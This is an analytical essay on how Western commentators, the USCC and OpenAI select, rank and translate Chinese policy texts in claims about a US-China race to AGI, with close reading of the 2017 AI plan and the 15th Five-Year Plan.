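# How Western writing on the AGI race selects and translates Chinese sources

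## What is claimed about China and AGI, and which Chinese texts could show it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans on most cognitive tasks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many American executives, officials and commentators have argued that the United States and China are racing to build it, and that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The evidence about the Chinese side comes from a fairly small set of government plans, official summaries of closed meetings, articles in Party newspapers and remarks by company founders. Nearly all of it is in Chinese. English-speaking readers mostly see it in translation or paraphrase, so their understanding depends heavily on which texts writers pick and which English words translators choose.

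In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel chartered by Congress, released its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* quotes this remark to cast doubt on it. To judge between them, a reader needs to know which Chinese text shows such a race and who wrote it.

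### Four claims that sound alike

Helberg's sentence packs several claims together, and writers often use evidence for the weakest of them to support the strongest. They are, with the evidence each would need:

- China wants to lead the world in AI. A central government document that sets leadership as a goal would be enough.
- China wants AGI. This needs a text whose author describes AI at or above human level and aims for it. It also needs an answer to who "China" is, since a start-up founder and the State Council (the central government's cabinet) are equally Chinese.
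- The Chinese state has made AGI a priority. A single mention won't do. The evidence would be a high-ranking text that singles AGI out, followed by what follows a real priority in any government: targets, money, an office in charge.
- The Chinese state is racing the United States to AGI. On top of all that, this needs some sign that officials measure their AGI effort against the American one, such as a deadline tied to the rival or a sudden concentration of chips and funds.

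Hardly anyone disputes that China wants to lead in AI. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the wording of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). In March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 (USCC, *China Bulletin*, 2026). It promises "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other frontier fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in the 2021 plan. The plan's tone is more debatable. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in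 the Chinese business outlet Caixin, found it "remarkably subdued" on AI.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, presented the wider dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The piece quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". The claim is about leadership in AI, but a reader already thinking about AGI will easily take it to be about AGI. The Skeptic accepts that Chinese leaders are "all in on AI" but denies that this amounts to a race to AGI.

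Some people in China want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats such talk as an exception among Chinese developers and names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. ChinaTalk's longer list also includes the heads of Zhipu and MiniMax, so it covers a good share of the best-known Chinese start-ups. Robin Li of Baidu, by contrast, thinks today's best AI is far from AGI. None of these executives writes state policy.

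Evidence for a state priority is much thinner. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China's top leaders "have yet to make it a national priority or target". The Five-Year Plan came out later and was soon followed by a forum post headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The relevant passage is half a sentence in chapter 12 of the plan. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and the like, the planners add "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in the English translation by EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

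The plan has 62 chapters, on subjects as far apart as computing power and population ageing, so its half-sentence on AGI shows little more than that the planners approve of the work. "AI+", the policy of spreading AI through the economy and public services, gets much more attention. It has most of a chapter in the plan, State Council guidance from 2025, and a place in both the 2025 and 2026 Government Work Reports, the premier's annual statement of tasks. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the 2026 report does not mention AGI. She concluded that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing over the longer term but not pressing enough for a one-year agenda.

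The text in ChinaTalk's debate that comes closest to supporting the claim that China is actually racing the United States is a February 2025 article by Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. Gao wrote that the world is moving from weak AI to strong AI (AI with human-like general reasoning) and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The Skeptic counters with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's statement that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition", which the Believer dismisses as diplomacy. ChinaTalk mostly sided with the Skeptic, but said that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, would be a reason to reconsider. A relevant line in the new Five-Year Plan calls for feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". Such studies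 are far from actual clusters, but the Believer could not cite even these in early 2025.

### How much AI is AGI?

Definitions of AGI range from broad competence to superiority over every living human, and what a Chinese text can prove depends on which one is used. The USCC's demanding definition requires systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke give what they call the most common definition, AI that can match or outperform humans on most cognitive tasks, and Brookings uses nearly the same one. Eddie Wu's definition is less demanding and more commercial. His AGI would be able to do more than 80% of what humans can do, and he cares about it because wages make up half of the world's GDP.

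In the weakest sense of AGI, generality means only breadth. One reply to the forum post argued that "artificial general intelligence" implies no more than an AI that is capable across several domains, which today's large language models arguably are already. A Chinese official who endorses such systems has therefore endorsed AGI in this sense, without committing to anything the USCC had in mind. The ambiguity is greater in Chinese, because 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which translators often turn into "AGI", can also mean general-purpose AI.

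ChinaTalk's definition of "AGI-pilled" also includes a timeline. It means believing that AI surpassing humans in essentially all relevant domains is likely within years rather than decades. The timeline matters especially for the claim that China is racing to AGI, because a government can hope for human-level AI around mid-century and fund research into it without racing anybody.

### Whose text is it?

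Alice Miller, who analysed China for the CIA from 1974 to 1990, ranked official comment by its issuer's place "in the institutional hierarchy", a rule that The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) turned into a visual guide. 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* sets out her three classes: authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. It also warns that she had commentary on American foreign policy in view, so carrying the rule over to domestic technology policy is an extension. For AI it gives roughly this order, from the top down:

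1. Five-Year Plans. The drafters of the 15th write in their preamble that it follows the recommendations of the Party's Central Committee, sets out "the strategic intentions of the state" and guides the conduct of everyone else. These plans are looser than they once were. Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan* notes that in 2006 the Chinese word for "plan" changed from *jihua* to *guihua*, a move from prescription towards guidance.
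2. Politburo readouts. The Politburo is the Party's 24-member leadership body, and a readout is the official summary of a closed meeting. In spring 2023 one such summary contained a call for the development of 通用人工智能, according to ChinaTalk the first time the top leaders had used the term.
3. State Council plans, such as the AI plan of 2017. Even here the phrases do not all weigh the same. Rogier Creemers, one of its translators, thought that several were there only "to soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that needs consensus.
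4. Ministry and local measures. After the 2023 readout the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described aimed at data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each, tiny by American standards. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced initiatives of their own.
5. Party newspaper commentary. An editorial in the *People's Daily* represents the paper and hence the Central Committee. An opinion piece in the same paper ranks lower, and so does the "quasi-authoritative" commentary that appears under a pen name.
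6. State-funded institutes. The think tank CAICT, for instance, puts the use of cloud computing in China at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. Figures like these help to show what officials are hearing, and they commit no one.
7. Individual scientists. Gao Wen's article belongs here, although he published it in the *People's Daily* and runs a major laboratory.
8. Company executives. After DeepSeek's success Liang Wenfeng met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. He and Li supposedly discussed the 2025 Government Work Report, and what came out was AI+ and the wide application of large models. Access to the leadership did not put AGI into the text.

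The top of this list is open to argument. By Miller's rule alone, a Politburo readout might outrank a Five-Year Plan, since no state body stands above the Politburo. But a readout is short and rarely defines its terms, while the plan sets out the Party's recommendations in more detail and is approved by the legislature. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls the report to the Party's National Congress arguably the most authoritative document. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the new plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if a Politburo readout does not count as such a document and 通用人工智能 means AGI.

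### How a phrase travels down

Creemers compares Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid. The leadership fills the top glass with its view of the country's main problem, and smaller problems and tasks run down into the glasses below. A Five-Year Plan therefore leads to further plans, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) lists some that followed from the 14th, published in Chinese on 12 March 2021. A plan for the big data industry came out that November, one for national standards in December, and one for the market in technology in September 2022. If the 15th keeps a similar pace, the sector plans that could show whether anyone has allocated money to "general AI" would begin to appear around November 2026.

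Lower officials have their own reasons to act on a central phrase. A participant in the forum thread claimed, without giving a source, that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the priorities in a Five-Year Plan. Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* says the centre often gives provinces and cities some flexibility in carrying out policy. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium told the DigiChina forum that local governments had rushed to build data centres to hit regional targets, often without regard to actual demand, and that the new plan is partly an attempt to rein them in. So when a province announces an AGI initiative, it may reflect what its officials think will please Beijing more than what Beijing wants.

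A couple of months after the 2023 readout, a *People's Daily* opinion piece referred to the Politburo meeting and explained 通用人工智能 as AI that can do many tasks, unlike specialised AI. It added that such AI was still at an early stage. ChinaTalk's Skeptic treats this as the official clarification. The piece is good evidence of how the phrase was meant to be understood, but it has much less authority than a Politburo statement, and the leadership did not sign it.

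Teaching slides from the University of Würzburg suggest checking each text's document type, issuing body, date and document number, and whether other documents refer to it. A phrase that later documents repeat and back with funding is better evidence than one that appears only once.

### Who puts the texts into English

Three American organizations do much of this work. DigiChina, a Stanford University project with major funding from the Ford Foundation, has published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in 2019, has an in-house translation team led by a former CIA linguist. CSET reported a collection of more than 500 translations in its *2023 Annual Report*. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), part of the US Department of the Air Force, combines expert work with machine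 translation in its series *In Their Own Words*.

The CASI and DigiChina collections overlap. CASI's entry for the 2017 plan comes from New America, a think tank that was Stanford's partner in DigiChina. A writer who cites both collections for a line in that plan has probably cited the same translation twice.

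## Where do writers on the AGI race get their Chinese evidence?

The 2024 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a good place to trace the evidence because it includes both a call for a race to AGI and notes citing its sources. The call appears in chapter 3, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The relevant notes are those on the recommendation itself and on the passages about what Beijing wants from AI. A single chapter cannot show how writers on the AGI race generally use their sources.

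### What the Commission cited

Neither the recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" nor the definition of AGI that follows it has a note, although the Commission writes that AGI "is generally defined" that way, without saying by whom. The recommendation does not mention China, and the commissioners take it for granted that there is a rival to race. They ask Congress to fund the programme, to allow multiyear contracts with AI and data centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI supplies a top procurement rating.

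The closest thing to evidence is a paragraph with five notes, on page 180, under a heading about the two countries vying for "AI supremacy".

| What the Commission writes | What it cites | Language | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese commentators saw AlphaGo's 2017 victory at Go as a "Sputnik moment" | A 2019 talk | English | An investor |
| The 2017 plan was meant to make China a leader in AI by 2030 | The same talk, and an archived State Council page | English and Chinese | The investor, and the State Council |
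| ChatGPT surprised China's AI industry | A newspaper article | English | An American newspaper |
| The premier announced "AI+" in his 2024 work report | A think-tank article and a Hong Kong newspaper | English | The premier, at second hand |
| Beijing invests heavily in AI and wants to "leapfrog" the US military | Testimony and two studies by CSET researchers | English | American analysts |

These are eight different sources, one of them in Chinese. Although the premier's report is a high-ranking public document, the Commission quotes a sentence of it from other people's articles. None of the five statements is about AGI. On the next page, the Commission does write of a "race for superior AI across industries", which is the weaker claim about leadership in AI.

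The Commission's paragraph on China's AI goals also leaves out the Politburo's 2023 readout on 通用人工智能, the first text anyone would cite to show that the Chinese leadership wants AGI. The paragraph goes from the 2017 plan to ChatGPT in late 2022 and then to AI+ in March 2024.

The Commission makes more use of Chinese texts elsewhere in the chapter. Of the first 129 endnotes, which run from the introduction to the passages on computer chips, eleven include a source recognisable as Chinese by its title or link. Some of these sources are high-level official texts, including the 14th Five-Year Plan and a speech by Xi that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in 2022. They support claims that China wants to lead in technology and depend less on foreign suppliers. The *Qiushi* text appears in three of the eleven endnotes and again in a footnote on page 176, so the range of sources is a little smaller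 than the count suggests. From note 66, where the part on AI begins, only four notes include anything in Chinese: the 2017 plan, an article on a Chinese military website, and two pieces from the technology press about Huawei.

### Lovely's critique and the reply to it

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, went through the report on the day it came out and found only a handful of mentions of AGI in nearly 800 pages, all of them in the recommendations, and "remarkably little analysis" of China's intentions. He added that he was not claiming China is definitely not rushing to build AGI. He wanted to know why, if Helberg had solid evidence, none of it was in the report. Helberg did not answer his request for comment.

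Lovely also listed technical errors. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, in the paragraph on China's AI goals, and they call OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. He noted that their definition of AGI requires systems to be "as good as" humans and, in the same sentence, to surpass the sharpest humans. Lovely made an error himself when he wrote that the report has 344 endnotes, since chapter 3 alone has more than 620.

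In the forum discussion of Lovely's article, one commenter welcomed the pushback but called it badly flawed. Lovely had attacked the Commission for its lack of references but supplied almost none himself. His main Chinese document was the 2017 plan, which the commenter thought useless for guessing what Beijing privately wants now, because almost everyone had changed their minds about AI since 2017. The commenter added that if China had secretly adopted a policy of racing, it had probably done so recently.

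The complaint is mostly fair. Lovely quoted New America's English translation of the plan. For later years he cited Xi's reported call for "more dialogue and cooperation" at Xi's meeting with Joe Biden in Lima that month. He also cited Matt Sheehan, an American specialist, who thought a Party document of July 2024 showed concern about AI safety among top leaders. Lovely warned readers to treat all this with caution. Still, his sceptical case relied on one old translation and one analyst's reading, the same kind of English-language sources the Commission used.

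Lovely answered that the 2017 plan was not the best guide to Chinese intentions, and that the Commission's failure to find evidence was itself "pretty convincing evidence". That would follow if the Commission had searched hard, but its notes suggest it didn't, because they omit the Politburo readout in the one place where it belonged. Lovely's article omits it too, so in November 2024 both sides of the argument were missing the most relevant high-level text. The report's lack of evidence therefore reflects how the chapter was put together more than it reflects Chinese intentions.

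Arguments from the endnotes also call for caution because Helberg could have known things that the notes don't record. USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says that commissioners receive classified as well as unclassified briefings, and that some of what they learn may go into a classified annex. For the 2024 chapter, though, the Commission names a public hearing, consultations with experts and open-source research as its basis, and readers outside government have nothing else to check.

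### The Commission after 2024

The commissioners have since written much less about AGI, at least in their most prominent material. Their list of topics for the 2025 report, which ranges from space to supply chains and electrification, names neither AI nor AGI. In March 2026 a research paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), brought the term back in a glossary. The entry now says that the Commission's 2024 report "defined" AGI in this way. This is more accurate than "generally defined", but the sentence it refers to has no source. The paper is about factories, and argues that open AI models need less computing power to put to use, so China can gather industrial data at scale without the best chips, and American export controls may not prevent that.

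A further report, in August 2026, was about data. The Commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said its main recommendation was a national data strategy for the United States. The annual report followed on 18 November 2026 with 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). UA.News' *US Commission* (2026), a summary of CNBC's coverage, focuses on the Chinese military's search for Nvidia chips and Chinese firms' remote use of such chips in Malaysia. Such claims are easier to document than a race to AGI, because procurement records and data centre contracts can show who is buying what. A claim about AGI depends on what officials are aiming for, and so on the wording of a few texts.

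### Why the evidence arrives in English

Part of the reason is that a congressional staffer can check an English source and usually cannot check a Chinese one. Another part is that few people in Washington read these documents for a living, and everyone relies on the same few. All three sources in note 76 of the USCC chapter come from CSET researchers. Ngor Luong, who wrote one of them and co-wrote another, appears in at least four other notes. Ben Murphy, CSET's Chinese translation manager, co-wrote the third, and the Commission also uses his study of the foreign technologies that China considers "chokepoints". The English text of the 14th Five-Year Plan in note 64 is also CSET's. For a white paper by the state think tank CAICT, the Commission used ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding publishes translations.

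Relying on such people is reasonable. The Commission cites a CSET study of government investment funds, subtitled "An Analysis of Chinese-Language Sources", for its finding that most of these funds fall short of their ambitions. A good secondary source like this is more useful to an organization than a Chinese original its staff can't read. The drawback is that a small group decides, by what it translates and studies, what everyone else can quote. A phrase in a 2023 meeting summary is much easier to miss than the 2017 plan, which has been available in full in English since the year it came out and which both the Commission and Lovely built their accounts around in 2024.

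Sceptics of the race claim get their Chinese evidence from the same places. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). His testimony linked to a DigiChina translation. Like Helberg, he makes his claim without qualification. It reads as a finding about what policymakers want, but a document that sets no AGI target shows only that they have not made one public.

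Particular English phrases spread in the same way. China has a programme to build data centres in its western provinces, where energy is cheap, to serve the crowded east. The programme's name has several English translations, and the Commission says in a footnote on page 191 that it chose "Eastern Data Western Computing" as "one of the most widely reported translations". That is a sensible way to name a construction programme, since nobody disputes what is being built. Applied to a disputed term like 通用人工智能, the same rule would let the most common translation in the press decide the meaning.

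Chinese sources can also be hard to access. The Commission often links to Internet Archive copies of Chinese texts from the websites of the State Council, the industry ministry and *Qiushi*. It gives no reason, but the practice is prudent because a copy stays readable if the original disappears or the Chinese server blocks foreign visitors. It only works for pages that someone saved in time.

The Commission also has difficulty meeting Chinese officials. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 that relays a Reuters report, describes the Commission's first visit to China in seven years, in late July 2026. Kuiken, who led the delegation, complained afterwards that it had failed to secure many of the meetings it wanted. In the article, Denis Simon, a long-time analyst of Chinese technology, says that Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral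 fact-finder, and that letting technology executives speak candidly to it would carry risks and bring Beijing little benefit. If he is right, the American body with the most influential published view on Chinese AGI ambitions is also one of the least likely to hear about them in person.

### What a paraphrase loses

Distortion can begin with the first citation. The Commission attributes the "Sputnik moment" to "Chinese commentators", but its note gives one source, a talk in English for the Asia Society by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China. Other people in China may well have made the comparison, but the note supports only that one investor did. The meaning can also be lost, even without translation. The Commission writes that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code", which Lovely thinks is a garbled version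 of a definition by the consultancy McKinsey.

News reports then shorten the evidence further. Helberg's sentence about China went out in a Reuters story of about 300 words, which outlets such as the Indian site ThePrint carried. Lovely objected that the story left the claim unchallenged and would reach far more readers than the report. News coverage can also change the speaker's apparent rank. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* begins by correctly attributing the idea to a commission of Congress, but someone who read only the headline would suppose that Congress itself had taken it up. A Chinese analyst who quoted that headline as evidence of American policy would make the same mistake as Western writers who cite a professor's essay as the view of "China".

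Chinese media do the same to American documents. In the body of the 观察者网 article, the Commission's August 2026 report warns that China's use of data may give it an advantage over the United States in AI. In the headline, the Commission clamours that China "holds every advantage" (占尽优势). The headline drops the "may" and makes the Commission sound much more frightened than it does in the body.

One sceptical source is a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, which Lovely reprinted at the end of his article. In it, Gwern relays what the podcaster Steve Hsu reported after meeting investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. The version that reaches Lovely's readers includes the sentence "There is no race." Hsu had spoken of a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up later, which Gwern interpreted as apathy. Gwern linked to the transcript, so readers can check Hsu's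 words, but Hsu was relying on private conversations, not on any Chinese text that others could read.

Writers can keep a source's qualifiers if they want to. For the Chinese military's use of AI, the Commission relies on a CSET study of almost 2,000 contracts from April to November 2020, of which 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. The commissioners call this a dated snapshot of unclassified purchases, note that it precedes ChatGPT, and repeat the warning in a footnote. Here they had a study with stated limits, but for Beijing's wider AI goals they had a talk, a few news articles and one plan.

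### What machine translation can and cannot do

Writers who read no Chinese can now use software to translate a ministry notice into readable English in seconds, instead of waiting for CSET or DigiChina. The Commission seems to have done this. Many of its Chinese sources are labeled "Translation" with no translator named, and some of the English looks like unchecked machine output.

The clearest case is the first endnote of the USCC chapter. It translates the headline of a March 2023 Xinhua report on a meeting between Xi and business representatives, and lists "Wang Huning, Cai Qiding, and Xue Xiang" among those present. The Chinese, 王沪宁蔡奇丁薛祥, names Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang without spaces between them, and the translator, human or machine, split the last two names in the wrong place. Cai and Ding sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of men who lead the Party,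 and Ding is also the vice premier whom ChinaTalk's Skeptic quotes. The endnote also translates 民建, the short name of a minor political party with many members in business, as "Civil Construction".

In note 24 the Commission makes a smaller error of the same kind, attributing a 2024 policy on future industries to the industry ministry "and Seven Other Departments", when the Chinese 等七部门 means seven in all. In note 18 it translates 新型举国体制, a phrase in the title of a *People's Daily* article, as "New National System". The usual English is a new "whole-of-nation" system, meaning one that concentrates the country's resources on one goal. A reader searching the Commission's notes for signs of such a mobilisation would miss this title.

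None of these slips changes the Commission's argument. To its credit, the Commission printed the Chinese titles next to the English, so anyone who reads Chinese can correct the mistakes. Today's language models would probably get the names right, so such errors should become rare.

A machine translation can be fluent and still leave the meaning of a text ambiguous. In a forum thread on whether China is racing to AGI, one participant ran an essay by Yin Hejun, China's science minister, through Google Translate. Without knowing any Chinese, the participant could get the general drift of a minister's own text, a much more authoritative source than most of what circulates in English. The translation used "universal AI" twice and "general AI" once, mostly in connection with language models and with little elaboration. The participant concluded that Beijing wants to speed up AI as it would any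 useful technology, with no particular belief in AGI.

That may be a fair reading of the essay, but those three phrases aren't enough to support it. "Universal AI" and "general AI" may translate the same Chinese term or two different ones, and a reader can't tell which from the English. Checking the original would quickly settle that, but if Yin wrote 通用人工智能, the term alone would not show whether he meant AI that equals human beings or AI with many uses. To work that out, a reader needs the surrounding sentences and some knowledge of how officials had been using the term. For this reason another participant, though only about 70% sure of the point, urged considerable caution with machine translations from Chinese. A translation program has to choose one English phrase, and it normally gives no sign that there was a choice.

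People also have to choose the quotations, even when they use translation software. Yin also described AI as the new focus of competition between great powers, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group working on AI safety, put that line near the top of its English summary. The participant with Google Translate had the whole essay but came away with a different emphasis, and could not tell whether the line was a considered judgement or a stock phrase.

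## What does the 2017 plan say China should achieve by 2030?

Most Western statements about China's AI goal for 2030 go back to one sentence in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council dated the plan 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The sentence is in the second of the Chinese original's six parts, as the last of three steps.

| By | AI technology and applications | Core AI industry | Related industries |
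|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Some at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, in theory as well | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |

The sums measure the size of an industry. The plan has no overall budget, though a reader who sees "1 trillion RMB" in a headline could easily mistake it for one. Under the plan, public money is to guide and the market to lead, and officials are to draw on existing government funds, venture capital and company money. The State Council's official English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), gives the trillion yuan (then about $148 billion) as the output of "artificial intelligence industries" and omits the larger figure for related industries.

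These sums are the only numerical targets in the three steps. The plan gives no test for a "world-leading level", but it calls for annual and mid-term reviews and for adjustments as the technology changes.

By 2030, the plan also calls for major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, much wider use of AI in industry, government and defence, and a fuller set of laws and ethical rules. AGI is not a goal for any of the three target years, and 通用人工智能 occurs only once in the plan, in a list of research topics. The plan comes closer to the idea in a research task on "hybrid" intelligence, in which people and machines work together. The drafters hope such systems will learn and think at a level near or above that of humans. This is very ambitious, but the task has no date and doesn't concern machines alone. No sentence in the plan supports the claim that it made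 2030 China's deadline for AGI.

### The 2030 sentence in English

The two clauses that matter in the sentence are 人工智能理论、技术与应用总体达到世界领先水平 (word for word, "AI theory, technology and applications overall reach world-leading level") and 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心 ("become world main AI innovation centre"). Neither clause names China or has a word for "will" or "should", and Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to supply the subject, the modal verb and the articles.

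Two groups translated the whole plan in 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) is the version Lovely quoted and CASI lists. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is less well known. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017) briefly summarizes the plan on a website about Chinese law.

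| Version | World-leading level, with 总体 | Innovation centre, with 主要 |
|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | "should achieve world-leading levels" | "the world's primary AI innovation center" |
| Foundation for Law and International Affairs | "achieve the world's leading level" | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" |
| China Justice Observer | "will generally be world-leading" | Left out |
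| China's State Council, in English | Left out | "a global innovation center in this field" |

Only China Justice Observer keeps 总体, as "generally". The drafters wrote 部分 ("some") for 2025 and 总体 for 2030 because they wanted to go from strength in some fields to strength on the whole, which leaves room for weak spots. Without 总体, the goal seems to cover every theory, technology and application. The omission was probably an accident, since DigiChina's translators kept "overall" in the 2020 step, where it stands before a noun and is easier to fit into English. The Foundation's translators made the opposite mistake with the industry's 2030 goal, lowering it from an internationally leading level (国际领先水平) to an "international advanced level", although "advanced" is the drafters' word for 2020.

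主要 is harder to translate because it can mean "primary", which implies a single top centre, or "major", which implies one of several. The plan uses the word both ways. In the 2025 step, AI becomes the 主要动力, the single "main driving force" of industrial upgrading. The opening part refers to 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", where 世界主要 comes before a noun, as it does in the 2030 sentence.

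Official English sources word the 2030 goal inconsistently. The State Council's summary refers to "a global" centre. A day later, Wang (2017) wrote "the world's premier" in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, for the state broadcaster CGTN. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024) uses both "a major global AI innovation center" and "the world's major AI innovation center" within a few lines. Elsa Kania, one of the DigiChina translators, wrote "premier" in the commentary that accompanied their translation, which uses "primary".

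So the grammar allows either reading, though there is some evidence against a claim to sole first place. The plan reports that China is already second in the world in scientific papers and patents, but it never says that China should become 世界第一, first in the world. Perhaps the best English translation is in AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*, which has China becoming a "leading world center for artificial intelligence innovation". That phrase is strong but allows for other leading centers.

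### A level and a leader

A world-leading level is a standard that several countries can reach, just as many universities are world-leading. The plan itself uses 领先 ("leading") for several organisations at once. It calls for a number of globally leading AI companies by 2020 and a group of globally leading centres for research and training by 2030. It describes Chinese speech and image recognition as already world-leading in 2017, though it says the country as a whole lags. The section on tasks calls for Chinese AI to join the world's front ranks (跻身世界前列), which implies that other countries are there too.

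Only one country can be "the world leader", and China could become it only by passing the United States. Replacing "world-leading" with "the world leader" is a small change, and harmless for many purposes. A country that is world-leading overall in theory, technology and applications would be at least level with the United States, and in 2017 China had a long way to catch up. "China wants to lead the world in AI" is therefore a fair loose summary, but it is wrong to treat it as a stated aim of beating a named rival, because the State Council names no rival in the plan.

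### From "world-leading" to "overtake us"

Western sources began describing the 2030 goal as AI leadership almost as soon as the plan was released. The subheading of The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) has China becoming "the world leader in the field by 2030", though the article itself quotes the goal as "premier global AI innovation center". The AP report, by Mcdonald (2017), has "AI leadership" in its headline and "a global leader" in its first sentence. It predates DigiChina's translation, published on 1 August, so its wording did not come from there. An undated infographic by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung states without qualification that in 2030 "China becomes the world's leader in AI".

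Chinese state media brought in the United States just as early. Wang reported for CGTN that by 2020 Chinese companies and research facilities should be at the same level as "leading countries like the US", where the Chinese original has only "the world's advanced level". Evidently a journalist at a state broadcaster also thought the United States was the obvious yardstick, which slightly supports reading the plan that way.

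Specialists shortened the goal too. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) complain about "numerous unfounded reports" that China had surpassed the United States, and they quote DigiChina's translation of the 2030 goal, which is to reach a world-leading level. But in a table of policy documents, where space was short, they describe the plan as a roadmap for China "to dominate AI sector globally by 2030". Paul Triolo had helped to translate the plan the summer before, so it is no surprise that other writers make the same change. Years later, a Fox News report on OpenAI's policy proposals claimed that the Chinese Communist Party "has said that it wants to be the supreme player in AI by 2030", which is stronger than anything in the plan.

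OpenAI's version comes from a letter of 13 March 2025 by Chris Lehane, then its vice president for global affairs, answering a White House request for ideas on AI policy (Lehane, 2025). Lehane writes that America's "world-leading AI sector" is approaching AGI, with a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two pages later, the Party is "determined to become the global leader by 2030". The first sentence mentions AGI and 2030 together. It also uses "world-leading", the State Council's phrase for China's hopes, to describe the United States, the country that is ahead.

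Lehane cites no source for either statement. The letter's footnotes cover American parents and students, ChatGPT's users and the law on federal preemption, and its outside link on a Chinese subject goes to a Cisco blog post about security risks in DeepSeek's model. Lehane builds on OpenAI's policy proposals, *AI in America* (2025), which describe AI as a race that America "can and must win". Their pages on competitiveness and security mention neither the 2030 date nor a Chinese document.

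On 27 October 2025 Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again, claiming that China is building power stations to serve a "goal to overtake the US and lead the world on AI" by 2030. He gives figures for new power capacity in 2024 (429 gigawatts in China, against 51 in the United States), but again no source for the goal. The claim is also stronger than in March, when he described the Party as determined. He could defend that judgement by pointing to the Party's conduct, but a goal with a date should be written down somewhere. The 2017 plan is the obvious candidate, since its subject and year match, but it doesn't include overtaking the United States. An undated opinion piece on the Fox News site has a similar sentence, "determined to overtake us as the global leader on AI by 2030", followed by a list of Chinese advantages that begins almost word for word like the one in the March letter.

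### Competition in the plan

The plan names no rival, but the State Council clearly saw AI as a contest between states and wanted China to come out of it stronger. The first paragraph sets out to build China's "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI. The plan calls AI the new focus of international competition, in which China should seize the "strategic initiative" (战略主动). By 2030 China should occupy the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI technology. The plan also refers to leapfrog development and to leading the world in new trends. One of its six tasks is military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between civilian and military users, with AI supporting command decisions, war games and weapons.

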